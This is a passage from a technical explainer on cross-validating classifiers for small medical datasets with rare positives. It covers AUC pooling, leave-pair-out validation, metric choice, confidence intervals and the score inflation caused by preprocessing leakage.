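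Researchers still disagree about whether to pool the folds or average their AUCs. The *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), which documents software for analysing medical images, describes pooling ten folds into one ROC curve, a plot of sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The stated reason is that this resembles leave-one-out cross-validation, which the manual describes as reliable and low in bias. This is a poor reason, because leave-one-out can seriously underestimate the AUC. Baygin and colleagues also prefer a pooled curve, but because it is more transparent. A pooled curve can be useful as an illustration, or when the analyst wants to penalise models whose scores are not comparable across folds. Otherwise, the average is safer to report as the main result.

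With ten positives, five folds are often a better compromise than ten. Each fold then has 2 positives and 18 negatives, giving 180 valid pairs in total, but each model trains on 8 positives instead of 9. Using more folds than positives is worse still, because some folds then have no positives and their AUC is undefined.

### Leaving out one pair at a time

Leave-pair-out cross-validation uses every positive-negative pair without comparing scores from different models:

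1. Leave out one positive and one negative.
2. Run the whole learning procedure on the remaining cases.
3. Check whether the resulting model gives the positive a higher score than the negative, counting a tie as half.
4. Repeat for every such pair and average the results.

If i is a positive, j is a negative, and f₋ᵢⱼ is the model trained without either of them, the estimate is

AUC = (1 / n₁n₀) × Σᵢ Σⱼ H( f₋ᵢⱼ(i) − f₋ᵢⱼ(j) )

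where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives, and H is 1 for a positive difference, 0.5 for zero and 0 for a negative one. Every training set has the same class ratio, so the bias from imperfect stratification doesn't arise.

Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues (2009), in *A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies*, recommended this method for small samples. Their later simulation study, *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* (2011), found it almost unbiased, with a variance as low as that of the best alternatives.

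The main drawback is computation. The running example requires fitting 900 models, compared with 100 for leave-one-out and 10 for a single run of ten-fold cross-validation. This is easy for a small logistic regression but may be impractical for a procedure with extensive tuning.

Averaging AUCs over repeated cross-validation often works about as well as leave-pair-out cross-validation. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, using simulated datasets of 50 or 100 cases, a quarter or half of them positive. Leave-pair-out and 40 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation performed too similarly for them to recommend one over the other. Leave-one-out was clearly worst, with an AUC that was 0.274 too low on average in the least favourable setting.

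Leave-pair-out also doesn't produce a single ranking of the patients, so it can't give a ROC curve. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) solves this by leaving out every possible pair, including pairs from the same class, and ranking each case by the number of pairs in which it scores higher. For 100 patients, this requires training 4,950 models. In simulations with 30 cases, the resulting AUC was about as accurate as that of ordinary leave-pair-out for a linear model, but slightly too low for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The estimates varied most when only three of the 30 cases were positive.

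### Which metric to use

Even a correctly estimated AUC can hide a large share of false alarms, as the first section showed. That share depends on the prevalence. If s is the sensitivity, f is the share of negatives that the model wrongly labels positive, and π is the prevalence, then

precision = sπ / [ sπ + f(1 − π) ]

The classifier in Baygin and colleagues' example from that section has s = 68% and f = 4%. Suppose a clinic uses it to screen 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The classifier would detect 68 of them and give 396 false alarms, so about six in seven alarms would be false. The table adds this case to their two original cohorts.

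| Metric | 50% positive | 5% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Balanced accuracy | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Precision | 94.4% | 47.2% | 14.7% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Balanced accuracy is easy to combine across folds, since pooling and averaging agree when the number of cases in each class is the same from fold to fold. But like the AUC, it doesn't change with prevalence, so it can't show how many positive predictions will be false.

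Average precision reflects prevalence without requiring a threshold. To calculate it, the analyst goes down the ranked list of patients, records the precision at each positive, and averages these values. In Baygin and colleagues' example, average precision falls from 0.918 when half the cases are positive to 0.463 when 5% are. They note that its baseline is the prevalence, so a score of 0.30 is well above the baseline when prevalence is 2% but below it when prevalence is 50%.

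Prevalence is an unreliable baseline for average precision in very small folds. If a fold has one positive among ten patients, average precision is 1 divided by the positive patient's rank. Random scores then give 0.29 on average, even though prevalence is 10%. A single random ranking of all 100 patients gives 0.14 on average. An analyst who averages average precision over small folds should therefore compare the result with that of random scores on the same folds.

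The Matthews correlation coefficient measures the agreement between predicted and true labels, using all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In the ten-fold example, the pooled counts give an MCC of 0.44. MCC is undefined in the five folds without positive predictions, so pooling is the better option here too. Unlike F1, MCC stays the same if the analyst swaps the two classes. Treating "healthy" as the positive class in that example would raise F1 from 0.50 to 0.94 without changing any predictions.

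Steinert, Ruf and colleagues (2024), in *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification*, found that when both classes are equally important, the Matthews correlation had the lowest bias and was the least likely to give a good score by chance. Their synthetic datasets were balanced, so this finding may not apply when positives are rare. They also recommend using more than one metric. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) argues that the right measure depends on the problem.

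For a screening programme, reporting sensitivity together with precision at the expected prevalence is more helpful than reporting a single summary score. Missing a sick patient and alarming a healthy one have very different consequences, and these two measures show both kinds of error directly. A summary score combines the errors using weights that may not match the clinic's priorities.

### Thresholds chosen on the test folds

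All of these metrics except the AUC and average precision require a threshold, and an analyst who chooses it using the test folds is fitting part of the model to the test data. This makes the results optimistic even if no test data leaked into training, because the analyst is picking the best of many results.

The effect can be large when each fold has one positive and nine negatives. Suppose a model assigns random scores and, for each fold, the analyst chooses the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. The best threshold is always just below the positive's score, which gives a sensitivity of 100%. On average, half of the negatives score lower than the positive, so the mean balanced accuracy is 75%, although the model is useless. Using one threshold for all ten folds would reduce the bias but not remove it.

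Baygin and colleagues recommend treating the threshold as part of the learning procedure. The analyst can fix it in advance or choose it using only the training cases, then apply it unchanged to the test fold and pool the resulting counts.

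## How uncertain is the score, and what do repeated folds add?

A cross-validated score from a dataset with ten positives is very uncertain, and repeating the cross-validation with new folds often removes only a small part of that uncertainty. The score would change if the analyst divided the same patients into different folds, and it would usually change more if the clinic had collected data from different patients. Repetition averages out the effect of the division, but not the effect of which patients are in the dataset.

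### What repetition averages away

Repeated cross-validation runs cross-validation several times on the same data, with a new random division into folds each time, and averages the scores. Let V_sample be the variance due to which cases are in the dataset, and V_split the variance due to how the analyst divides them. The average of R runs then has variance

V_sample + V_split / R

More repeats shrink V_split / R towards zero but leave V_sample as it was.

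How the data are divided into folds can matter a great deal when positives are rare. In the Down syndrome sample from the previous section, two analysts who each ran cross-validation once could honestly have reported AUCs 0.16 apart. Averaging over 20 divisions removed most of that spread.

But a steady score can still be wrong. In *Estimating misclassification error*, Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues (2012) simulated 1,000 datasets with two equally common classes and compared repeated ten-fold cross-validation with the fitted model's error on thousands of other cases. In one setting, with 100 cases and 5 features, the model misclassified about 35% of cases, and a single run of cross-validation was typically off by 5.5 percentage points. Averaging 500 runs reduced this only to 5.0 points, and the formula above gives 5.1 for ten runs. In their main results for ten-fold cross-validation,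 differences between repeats account for only 4% to 18% of the mean squared error.

In that same setting, repeats on one dataset had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. An analyst who treated the 500 runs as independent would divide this by √500 and report a standard error of 0.1 points, but the typical error remaining after the repeats is 5 points. Some of that error arises because a particular model can be better or worse than its procedure's average, and repetition doesn't remove that either.

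### The limit set by the positives

Suppose cross-validation on the running example finds 7 of the 10 positives. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that should capture the true value in 95% of samples. For a proportion, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which contains every true sensitivity p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 70%:

| 0.70 − p | ≤ 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) / 10 ]

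Solving for p gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.89, so the result is compatible with a model that misses anywhere from 11% to 60% of sick patients. The next table shows how many patients the clinic would need for a narrower interval, if 10% of them have the disease and the model always finds 70% of those.

| Patients | Positives | Found | 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
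| 200 | 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 500 | 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |

Redrawing the folds leaves the clinic on the same row of this table. Repeating cross-validation 100 times tests each of the ten positives 100 times, giving 1,000 results. If 700 are correct, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 67% to 73%. That would be right for 1,000 different patients, but there are still only ten. Even the interval for seven correct out of ten, 40% to 89%, is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that one fixed model was tested, whereas the cross-validation score also depends on which cases the models learned from.

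The AUC has the same limit, although it uses the negatives too. For a fixed model with AUC A, tested on n₁ positives and n₀ negatives without ties, the variance of the measured AUC is

[ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above a random negative, and Q₀ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. A common approximation sets Q₁ to A/(2 − A) and Q₀ to 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.80 in the running example, this gives a standard error of 0.086. Adding 900 healthy patients would lower it only to 0.085, while adding 10 sick ones would lower it to 0.062.

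### Why error bars from the folds are too narrow

Many analysts report the average of the fold scores with an error bar based on their spread. If J scores have a standard deviation of S, the usual standard error is S/√J. This would be correct if the scores were independent, but with ten folds of 10 patients, any two models share 80 of their 90 training cases. Each test patient is also in the training data for the other nine models. Repeating the cross-validation adds more overlap, because every run tests the same patients.

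Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that the variance of k-fold cross-validation has no universal unbiased estimator, meaning no estimator that is right on average for every possible distribution of the data.

The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. Let μ be the expected error on a test case and σ² its variance. Errors on two cases in the same fold have covariance ω, because the same model made both predictions. Errors on two cases in different folds have covariance γ. With n cases in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validated error is

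[ σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ ] / n

The analyst can average the squared errors, the products of errors within folds, and the products of errors between folds. The expected values of these three averages are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², which gives three equations with four unknowns. Weighting the averages to match the formula gives the variance plus μ², and no other weighting removes μ² without changing the other terms.

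The theorem rules out only a variance estimator that is unbiased for every distribution. An unbiased estimator may still exist for some restricted class of distributions, and a biased one can be close enough to be useful or can be designed to overestimate the variance. But Bengio and Grandvalet warn that estimators that ignore the correlations can grossly underestimate it.

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) measured how much the usual error bar can underestimate the uncertainty. The simulations used two balanced classes and a linear classifier with about 75% accuracy, and compared each cross-validated accuracy with the accuracy on 10,000 new cases. With 100 cases, 90% of the errors from leave-one-out cross-validation were within about 10 percentage points either way, while the usual formula gave an error bar of only 7.4 points.

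Varoquaux also tried 50 random splits, each holding out 20% of the cases for testing. The actual error fell only a little, to about 8 points, but the error bar shrank severalfold, to 2.0, and so overstated the gain in precision.

As a rule of thumb, Varoquaux suggests margins of error of 15 points for 30 cases, 10 for 100, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. Most of this error comes from having few test cases, not from unstable models. The errors were very similar when Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule, fixed in advance. These margins apply to overall accuracy with balanced classes, and sensitivity is much less certain when only 10 of 100 cases are positive. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulations to the AUC and also found that error bars on cross-validated averages were often too narrow.

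### Correcting for the overlap

Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed ways to estimate the variance that account for the choice of training set. The best known is a simple correction. If each of J scores comes from n_test test cases and a model trained on n_train cases, then

variance of the average = ( 1/J + n_test / n_train ) × S²

The usual formula for the standard error has only the 1/J term, and the corrected one adds n_test/n_train. For ten repeats of ten folds, J is 100 and n_test/n_train is 1/9, so the correction increases the sum in brackets from 0.01 to 0.121 and makes the standard error 3.5 times as large. Going from ten repeats to a hundred would reduce the usual standard error by more than two-thirds but the corrected one by only 4%, because the 1/9 doesn't shrink with more repeats.

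Nadeau and Bengio's correction assumes that all J scores have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is then S² × [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)], on average over datasets. The correction sets ρ to the share of cases in the test set, which is 0.1 with ten folds. Scores from random splits would have exactly this correlation if the model never changed and the only overlap was between test sets. The correction therefore allows for the limited number of test cases but not for the similarity of models trained on much the same data. It can be too small for unstable procedures such as decision trees.

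The formula also assumes independent random splits, so using it for folds, which never overlap within a run, is an approximation. The usual interval assumes that the average score is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when each fold has one positive.

Even so, the correction works well on Varoquaux's simulations. In the table, it multiplies each error bar from the 50 random splits by √13.5, or about 3.7. All table values are in percentage points.

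| Cases | Usual error bar | Corrected error bar | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.4 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 300 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The correction is slightly too small for the smallest datasets and almost exact for the larger ones.

In the running example, suppose the model finds the positive in 70 of the 100 test folds from ten repeats of stratified 10-fold cross-validation. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 61% to 79% for sensitivity, and the corrected one gives 38% to 102%. The corrected interval has a reasonable width, but it extends past 100% because it is symmetric around the average. The Wilson interval for 7 out of 10 stays below 100% and is a better choice for sensitivity.

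### Estimating the error by nesting

Bates and colleagues take a different approach, measuring how far cross-validation misses on the dataset itself. In their simulations, standard cross-validation intervals missed the true error two to three times as often as they should have. Their alternative works as follows:

1. Set aside one of the k folds.
2. Run cross-validation within the other k − 1 folds to get an estimated error, a.
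3. Train a model on all k − 1 folds and measure its error, b, on the fold set aside.
4. Calculate (a − b)² and subtract the sampling variance of b.
5. Do this for every fold and many random divisions, and average the results.

The subtraction is necessary because b is a noisy measurement. The result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation, which the method then scales to the full dataset. The method also adjusts the centre of the interval for the bias from training on fewer cases. Since the estimate can be unstable, and even negative, the method keeps the standard error between the usual value and √k times that value. Bates and colleagues call this nested cross-validation, but it is meant to measure uncertainty, not to choose a model's settings.

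Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared it with twelve other methods. They generated 500 datasets for each combination of problem and size, and approximated the true errors using 100,000 new cases. For datasets of up to about 100 cases, they recommend either of two methods:

- nested cross-validation with five folds and at least 25 repeats, which requires 625 models;
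- Conservative-Z, a second method from Nadeau and Bengio, which repeatedly splits the dataset in half and compares the scores from the two halves.

Conservative-Z tends to give intervals that are too wide, because scores from half the data vary more. For larger datasets, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend the corrected interval with at least 25 random splits, each using 90% of the cases for training. Training on only 70% or 80% produced intervals that contained the true error clearly less often. A simple interval from one run of cross-validation took little compute and was narrow, but it missed the true error too often, especially for decision trees.

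They also measured coverage separately for the final model's error and for the average error of models trained on full-size datasets. The results were similar, so the choice between these targets had little effect on which interval to use, although the difference matters in theory.

It is less clear how far these recommendations apply to rare classes. Most of the benchmark's classification problems were evenly balanced, and the largest listed majority class made up 75% of the cases. The benchmark also left out AUC and F1. Nested cross-validation can't handle these metrics because it needs a separate loss for each case. The corrected interval and Conservative-Z could in principle, but in the running example Conservative-Z would have to train and test on halves with about five positives each.

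### How often do intervals for the AUC contain the truth?

The largest test of these intervals for the AUC is in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), a study of benchmark datasets that is mainly about leakage. Roth held out half of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the resulting interval contained the AUC on the held-out half. Nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained it only 55% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier appropriate for an average of five scores raised this to 70%.

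Roth then compared several kinds of interval on about 1,760 datasets, using three repeats of five folds.

| Interval | Coverage, logistic regression | Coverage, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Usual standard error × 1.96 | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Larger multiplier for few scores | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Cross-validation rerun on bootstrap samples | 66.9% | 22.4% |
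| Standard deviation of fold scores × 1.96 | 87.4% | 86.5% |

None reaches 95%, but the test makes that unlikely because the AUC on the half set aside is also an estimate, with about as much sampling error as the cross-validated score. A rough calculation suggests that an interval with exactly the right standard error would contain that AUC only about 83% of the time. The usual interval is still much too narrow, but the corrected one is closer to adequate than 76% suggests. This may also help explain why the correction did better in the benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, who had far more precise reference values and used more splits with larger training sets.

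Roth recommends the interval with the highest coverage, which uses the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing by √k. Roth calls it Conservative-Z, but it is not Nadeau and Bengio's method of that name. Roth's interval is useful as a warning against the usual formula but has little theoretical basis. Scores from smaller folds vary more, so on the same dataset the interval would generally be wider with ten folds than with five, even though the average score is about equally precise.

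More data did not improve the usual interval's coverage, which was 57% for datasets with fewer than 200 cases and 56% for those with at least 5,000. As datasets grow, the score's error and its error bar both shrink, so the error bar remains too small by about the same factor.

Roth attributes the bootstrap's very low coverage for decision trees to the instability of trees. Duplicate cases are another likely cause. A bootstrap sample draws cases with replacement, so it contains some cases several times. Rerunning cross-validation on that sample can put one copy of a case in the training set and another in the test fold, where a tree that has memorised the case will classify it correctly.

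Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid this problem by resampling the predictions instead of the training data. They run cross-validation once, keep the prediction for each case when it was in the test fold, and draw bootstrap samples from those predictions. They then calculate the metric on each sample and take the interval from the resulting values, without training more models. On real datasets, they found that these intervals had about the right coverage or slightly more. The method works for any metric, including F1 and AUC, but it doesn't capture how the predictions would change if the models had been trained on different cases.

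The bootstrap can also fail completely with very few positives. If the models find all ten positives in the running example, every bootstrap sample has a sensitivity of 100%, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval for 10 out of 10 is 72% to 100%.

### Is repetition worth the computation?

The strongest reason to repeat cross-validation is that a result should not depend on an arbitrary random seed. Averaging over repeats also removes some real error, as in the simulations by Ounpraseuth and colleagues. It makes a lucky split harder to report too, provided researchers report the average and not the best repeat.

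Repetition can be more valuable for comparing procedures than for measuring a single procedure. If two procedures use the same folds, an unusually easy sample tends to raise both scores, so much of the sampling variation cancels out in the difference between them. A larger share of the remaining variation then comes from how the data were split into folds, which repetition reduces. Tsamardinos and colleagues found that repeating cross-validation with different folds led to better choices of settings and better final models.

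Vanwinckelen and Blockeel, among others, argue that repeating cross-validation gives false precision. As repeats accumulate, their average converges on the average over all possible divisions of one dataset, which can differ from the model's performance in the population. The shrinking error bar therefore measures only how precisely that dataset's average has been estimated. With Varoquaux's 50 splits, the error bar was 2 points while the actual error was 8.

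This is a good argument against the error bar, but not against averaging. For ten-fold cross-validation, Ounpraseuth and colleagues cite earlier work in which 10 to 30 repeats were enough for a stable estimate. The spread between repeats shows how much the average might still move, which can help an analyst decide when to stop. The interval should come from a method that accounts for the number of patients, however many times each was tested. For sensitivity, only the ten positive patients count.

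## How much does preprocessing the whole dataset first inflate the score?

The inflation depends mostly on whether the preprocessing uses the labels. Selecting the most predictive features using the whole dataset before cross-validation can raise the AUC by 0.15, and on a very small dataset it can make pure noise look perfectly predictable. Rescaling the features or filling in missing values beforehand usually changes the AUC by less than 0.005. But some steps that ignore the labels can still bias the estimate considerably, in either direction.

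### What belongs inside the training part

A preprocessing step belongs inside cross-validation if it learns anything from the data. Converting pounds to kilograms or taking a logarithm learns nothing, so the analyst can do it once at the start. Centring a feature on its mean is different, because the mean depends on which cases go into it. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, give the correct procedure for each split:

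1. Learn the preprocessing from the training cases alone.
2. Apply it to those cases and fit the model to the result.
3. Apply the same preprocessing, unchanged, to the test cases and score the model's predictions.

With ten folds in the running example, an analyst rescaling a blood measurement calculates its mean and standard deviation from 90 patients, then uses those two numbers to rescale the values for all 100. The numbers differ slightly from fold to fold. Common software, such as the pipelines in the Python library scikit-learn, does both steps automatically.

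Many researchers still preprocess the whole dataset before splitting it. Moscovich and Rosset examined the 20 papers published in *Science* between January 2017 and July 2018 that tested predictive models on held-out data, and judged that at least seven had done this. Three filtered a categorical feature by how often its values occurred, two standardised features, one cut a continuous variable at its percentiles, and one used principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many features with a few combinations that capture most of their variation.

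None of those seven steps used the labels, so the test cases influenced the preprocessing only through their features, which many statisticians consider harmless. Selecting features by how well they predict the outcome is riskier, because the test labels then influence the model that is scored against them.

### How feature selection turns noise into signal

Suppose the clinic measures 5,000 genes in its 100 patients, and none of the genes has anything to do with the disease. Each gene's correlation with the labels is then random, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The largest of p such correlations among n cases is roughly

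√(2 ln p / n)

which is about 0.4 for 5,000 genes and 100 patients. The formula slightly overestimates, and a closer figure is 0.38. If the measurements are normally distributed, that gene has an AUC of about 0.83 on these 100 patients, although its AUC on new patients would be 0.5.

Cross-validation on this gene alone will not expose the problem. The gene was chosen for its correlation with disease across all 100 patients, so on average the correlation is about as strong in one fold as in the others. If a model trained on nine folds learns that high values mean disease, this will usually hold in the tenth fold too, because that fold's labels helped to choose the gene. If the analyst instead chooses a gene using only the 90 training patients, its correlation with disease is still about 0.4 in those patients but averages zero in the other ten.

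A rare class makes the false signal larger when the metric is the AUC. An AUC based on ten positives varies more by chance, so the best of 5,000 such AUCs is further from 0.5. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the same correlation of 0.38 would correspond to an AUC of only about 0.72.

Analysts usually keep several features, and their false signals add up. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation with 20 cases, 6,000 random gene measurements and two arbitrary classes of ten. Selecting genes from all 20 cases before leave-one-out cross-validation gave no errors in 90.2% of the simulated datasets. Repeating the selection without each test case raised the median to 11 errors out of 20, close to the 10 expected from guessing.

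The number of errors in the correct version still ranged from 0 to 20. With only 20 cases, even a leakage-free procedure can therefore get a perfect score on noise, through chance rather than bias.

### Feature selection on real data

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two well-known cancer datasets, one of 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes each and one of 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes each. Earlier researchers had reported that a simple linear classifier achieved error rates of 6.5% and 0% using only a few genes.

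Ambroise and McLachlan got the same error rates when they selected genes using all the samples and then ran leave-one-out cross-validation. When they repeated the selection within each training set of a ten-fold cross-validation, the error rates rose to about 15% and 5%. Even these rates may be slightly too low, because they had already used all the samples to cut each dataset to 400 genes.

In a second experiment, Ambroise and McLachlan checked the corrected estimate against untouched data. They split the colon samples in half 50 times, selected genes and trained a different classifier on one half, and tested it on the other. The test error was above 15% however many genes they kept. Ten-fold cross-validation within the training half, with gene selection repeated in every fold, estimated this error with little bias.

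When there are thousands of genes to choose from, each fold may end up with an almost entirely different selection. This can worry an analyst who wants to publish a list of genes, but it does not invalidate the score, which measures the performance of the whole procedure, including gene selection.

Studies sometimes report the correct estimate less prominently than the optimistic one. Simon discusses a study that predicted whether breast cancer would spread within five years. Among the 44 patients whose cancer did not spread, the misclassification rate was 27% without proper cross-validation and 41% with it, but the 41% figure appeared only in an online supplement. A few years later, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* noted that a fairly large number of publications still selected genes on the complete dataset, although the bias was by then well known.

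The same problem arises in radiomics, which turns medical images into hundreds or thousands of numerical features. In *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, Demircioğlu (2021) ran stratified ten-fold cross-validation on ten public radiomics datasets, once selecting features inside the folds and once selecting them on the whole dataset first. For each version, Demircioğlu tried seven selection methods with several classifiers and kept the combination with the highest AUC. The table shows four of the datasets.

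| Dataset | Patients | Features | AUC, selection inside folds | AUC, selection first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (Toivonen) | 100 | 7,105 | 0.854 | 1.000 |
| Lung cancer (Hosny C) | 183 | 1,004 | 0.621 | 0.770 |
| Thyroid cancer (Park) | 768 | 940 | 0.631 | 0.698 |
| Prostate cancer (Song) | 260 | 264 | 0.965 | 0.985 |

The AUC rose in all ten datasets, by 0.09 on average, although two of the differences could easily be due to chance. The rise tended to be larger when there were fewer patients per feature, with a correlation of −0.72. In another lung cancer dataset, with 28% positives, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.42 to 0.72. This exceeds every increase in AUC, but Demircioğlu had chosen the models by AUC, and the correctly evaluated model happened to do badly on this metric.

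These differences measure only the effect of selecting features too early. Every score in the table is also the best of many, so even those from correct selection may be optimistic. Demircioğlu had no separate set of patients on which to check how far any score was from the truth.

### How target encoding leaks labels

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a patient's postcode, with the average label of the cases in it, counting positives as 1 and negatives as 0. If an analyst calculates the averages from the whole dataset, a test case i in a category with c members gets the value

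(1/c) × (yᵢ + the sum of the other c − 1 labels)

where yᵢ is its own label. The feature therefore contains 1/c of the answer.

Suppose the 100 patients in the running example belong to 20 doctors with five patients each, and the ten positives all have different doctors. The ten positives and the 40 negatives who share a doctor with them get a value of 1/5, and the other 50 negatives get 0. Each positive therefore outranks 50 of the 90 negatives and ties with 40, so this feature alone has an AUC of (50 + 20)/90 = 0.78, even if the choice of doctor has nothing to do with the disease.

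Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how the inflation depends on category size by adding a random category to eight datasets and comparing logistic regression under leaky and clean target encoding. The clean version calculated the test cases' values from training labels only.

| Average cases per category | 1/c | Rise in AUC from leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.059 |
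| 5 | 20% | 0.029 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.012 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.008 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.006 |

These rises are much smaller than in the doctors example, partly because the datasets had useful features as well. Sharma also smoothed the encoding, which reduces the weight of each label.

The score can still be inflated in a large dataset if its categories are small. With about five cases per category, the largest rise in AUC across the eight datasets was 0.098, in a survey of 6,366 people. The uninflated AUC there was only about 0.70, which left plenty of room for it to rise. In a wine dataset with an uninflated AUC of almost 1, the rise was close to zero.

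A test case can also benefit from the labels of other test cases. In *bioLeak*, a paper on software for detecting leakage, Korkmaz (2026) simulates 40 people with three measurements each and keeps all of a person's measurements in the same fold. Adding each person's average outcome as a feature raises the AUC from 0.54 to 0.92. For a person in the test fold, that average consists entirely of test labels, so constructing the folds carefully does not prevent the leakage.

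### Comparing the steps on many datasets

Roth compared many kinds of leakage on 2,047 two-class datasets, with a median of 1,901 cases and 18 features. Each experiment ran stratified five-fold cross-validation twice on the same folds, once correctly and once with a single deliberate error. The effect of the error is the difference between the two AUCs. Roth divides leakage into four classes:

- estimation leakage, in which steps such as scaling learn from the test cases' features;
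- selection leakage, in which test results influence the choice of model, settings or random seed;
- memorisation leakage, in which the training set contains copies of test cases, or oversampling adds copied or synthetic cases;
- boundary leakage, in which random folds ignore a division that matters in use, such as the one between past and future.

Target encoding learns averages from the whole dataset, as scaling does, but Roth classifies it as selection leakage because using the labels makes its effect much larger.

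Sharma's main experiment used a similar paired design. It tested five kinds of leakage on eight datasets, with three types of model and five random splits into training and test sets, giving 600 comparisons. For feature selection, Sharma added at least 150 noise features to each dataset and kept the best 25 or fewer. The table shows the average change in AUC from preprocessing the whole dataset first.

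| Step | Uses test labels | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | no | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling in missing values | no | not listed | −0.001 |
| PCA | no | +0.001 | not tested |
| Scaling, category encoding and PCA together | no | −0.007 | not tested |
| Feature selection, typical datasets | yes | +0.001 | not tested |
| Feature selection, many features per case | yes | +0.018 | +0.019 |
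| Target encoding | yes | +0.021 | +0.024 |

The two studies agree closely, even though Roth used real categories for target encoding and Sharma used random ones. Roth argues that textbooks put too much emphasis on scaling, the error that matters least.

Scaling has so little effect because it shifts and stretches a feature in the same way for training and test cases. Logistic regression without a penalty can compensate exactly by changing its coefficients, and a decision tree depends only on the order of the values, so the predictions stay the same. Scaling matters for penalised models and distance-based methods, such as nearest neighbours, but one test case among 100 hardly changes the mean or standard deviation. Roth found an average effect of 0.005 with 50 cases, 0.003 with 100 and at most 0.002 with 200 or more.

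Feature selection on the whole dataset has a small effect on typical datasets, but the effect can be larger when there are few cases relative to the number of features. With 18 noise features and 1,901 cases, the largest chance correlation is about 0.05, so there is little false signal to select. In Roth's 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten cases, the score rose by 0.018 on average, and the rise reached 0.10 in some datasets with about as many features as cases. Most of Demircioğlu's datasets had several features per patient, which may explain why the average rise was larger there.

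Roth also concludes that a dataset's size, number of features and class balance explain almost none of the variation in leakage once the type of leakage is known. But that analysis covered only seven experiments, none of them on feature selection, where the number of features per case clearly matters.

The inflation also depends on the type of model. In Sharma's experiment, selecting features first raised the AUC by 0.025 for logistic regression and nearest neighbours but by only 0.007 for random forests. Sharma suggests that random forests depend less on the selection because they can already ignore many irrelevant features.

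### When label-free preprocessing causes bias

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, allows one exception to the rule, which is that an analyst may keep the 1,000 features with the highest variance before cross-validation, because this filter ignores the labels and so gives the features no unfair advantage. Moscovich and Rosset show that such a filter can still bias the estimate, usually by making the model look worse than it is.

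A test case with an extreme value in some feature raises that feature's variance, so the filter is more likely to keep that feature. The test cases therefore tend to have more extreme values in the selected features than new cases would, which makes them harder to predict. In simulations with 100 or 1,000 features and at most 150 training cases, the cross-validated error of a linear regression was always higher than its error on new cases. In one setting with 20 to 25 training cases, an analyst would have rejected a useful model, because it appeared worse than always predicting zero in cross-validation but was better on new cases.

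For a simplified version of this filter, Moscovich and Rosset prove that the bias disappears as the number of cases grows and the number of features, p, stays fixed. If p grows and the number of cases stays fixed, the bias approaches p/n, where n is the number of training cases, and has no upper limit.

Grouping rare categories can have the opposite effect. Suppose a categorical feature has 100 equally common values, each with its own average outcome, which the model learns from 100 training cases. The analyst first merges all values that occur only once in the training and test data combined. If there is a single test case, its value stays separate when at least one training case shares it, because the test case counts as the second occurrence. A new case's value stays separate only if it already occurs at least twice in the existing data.

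Moscovich and Rosset's formulas give an expected squared error of 0.37 for the test case and 0.73 for a new case when the outcomes have no noise. Always predicting the overall average would give an error of 1. The leak therefore roughly halves the apparent error, even though it uses no test labels. In related simulations, the direction of the bias depended on the amount of noise and the size of the test set.

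They also construct an artificial preprocessing step that leaves every case in the dataset unchanged but replaces all new cases with the same fixed value. The cross-validated error is the same as without the step, but the model is useless on new data. No analyst would use this step, but it proves that ignoring the labels during preprocessing does not by itself limit the bias.

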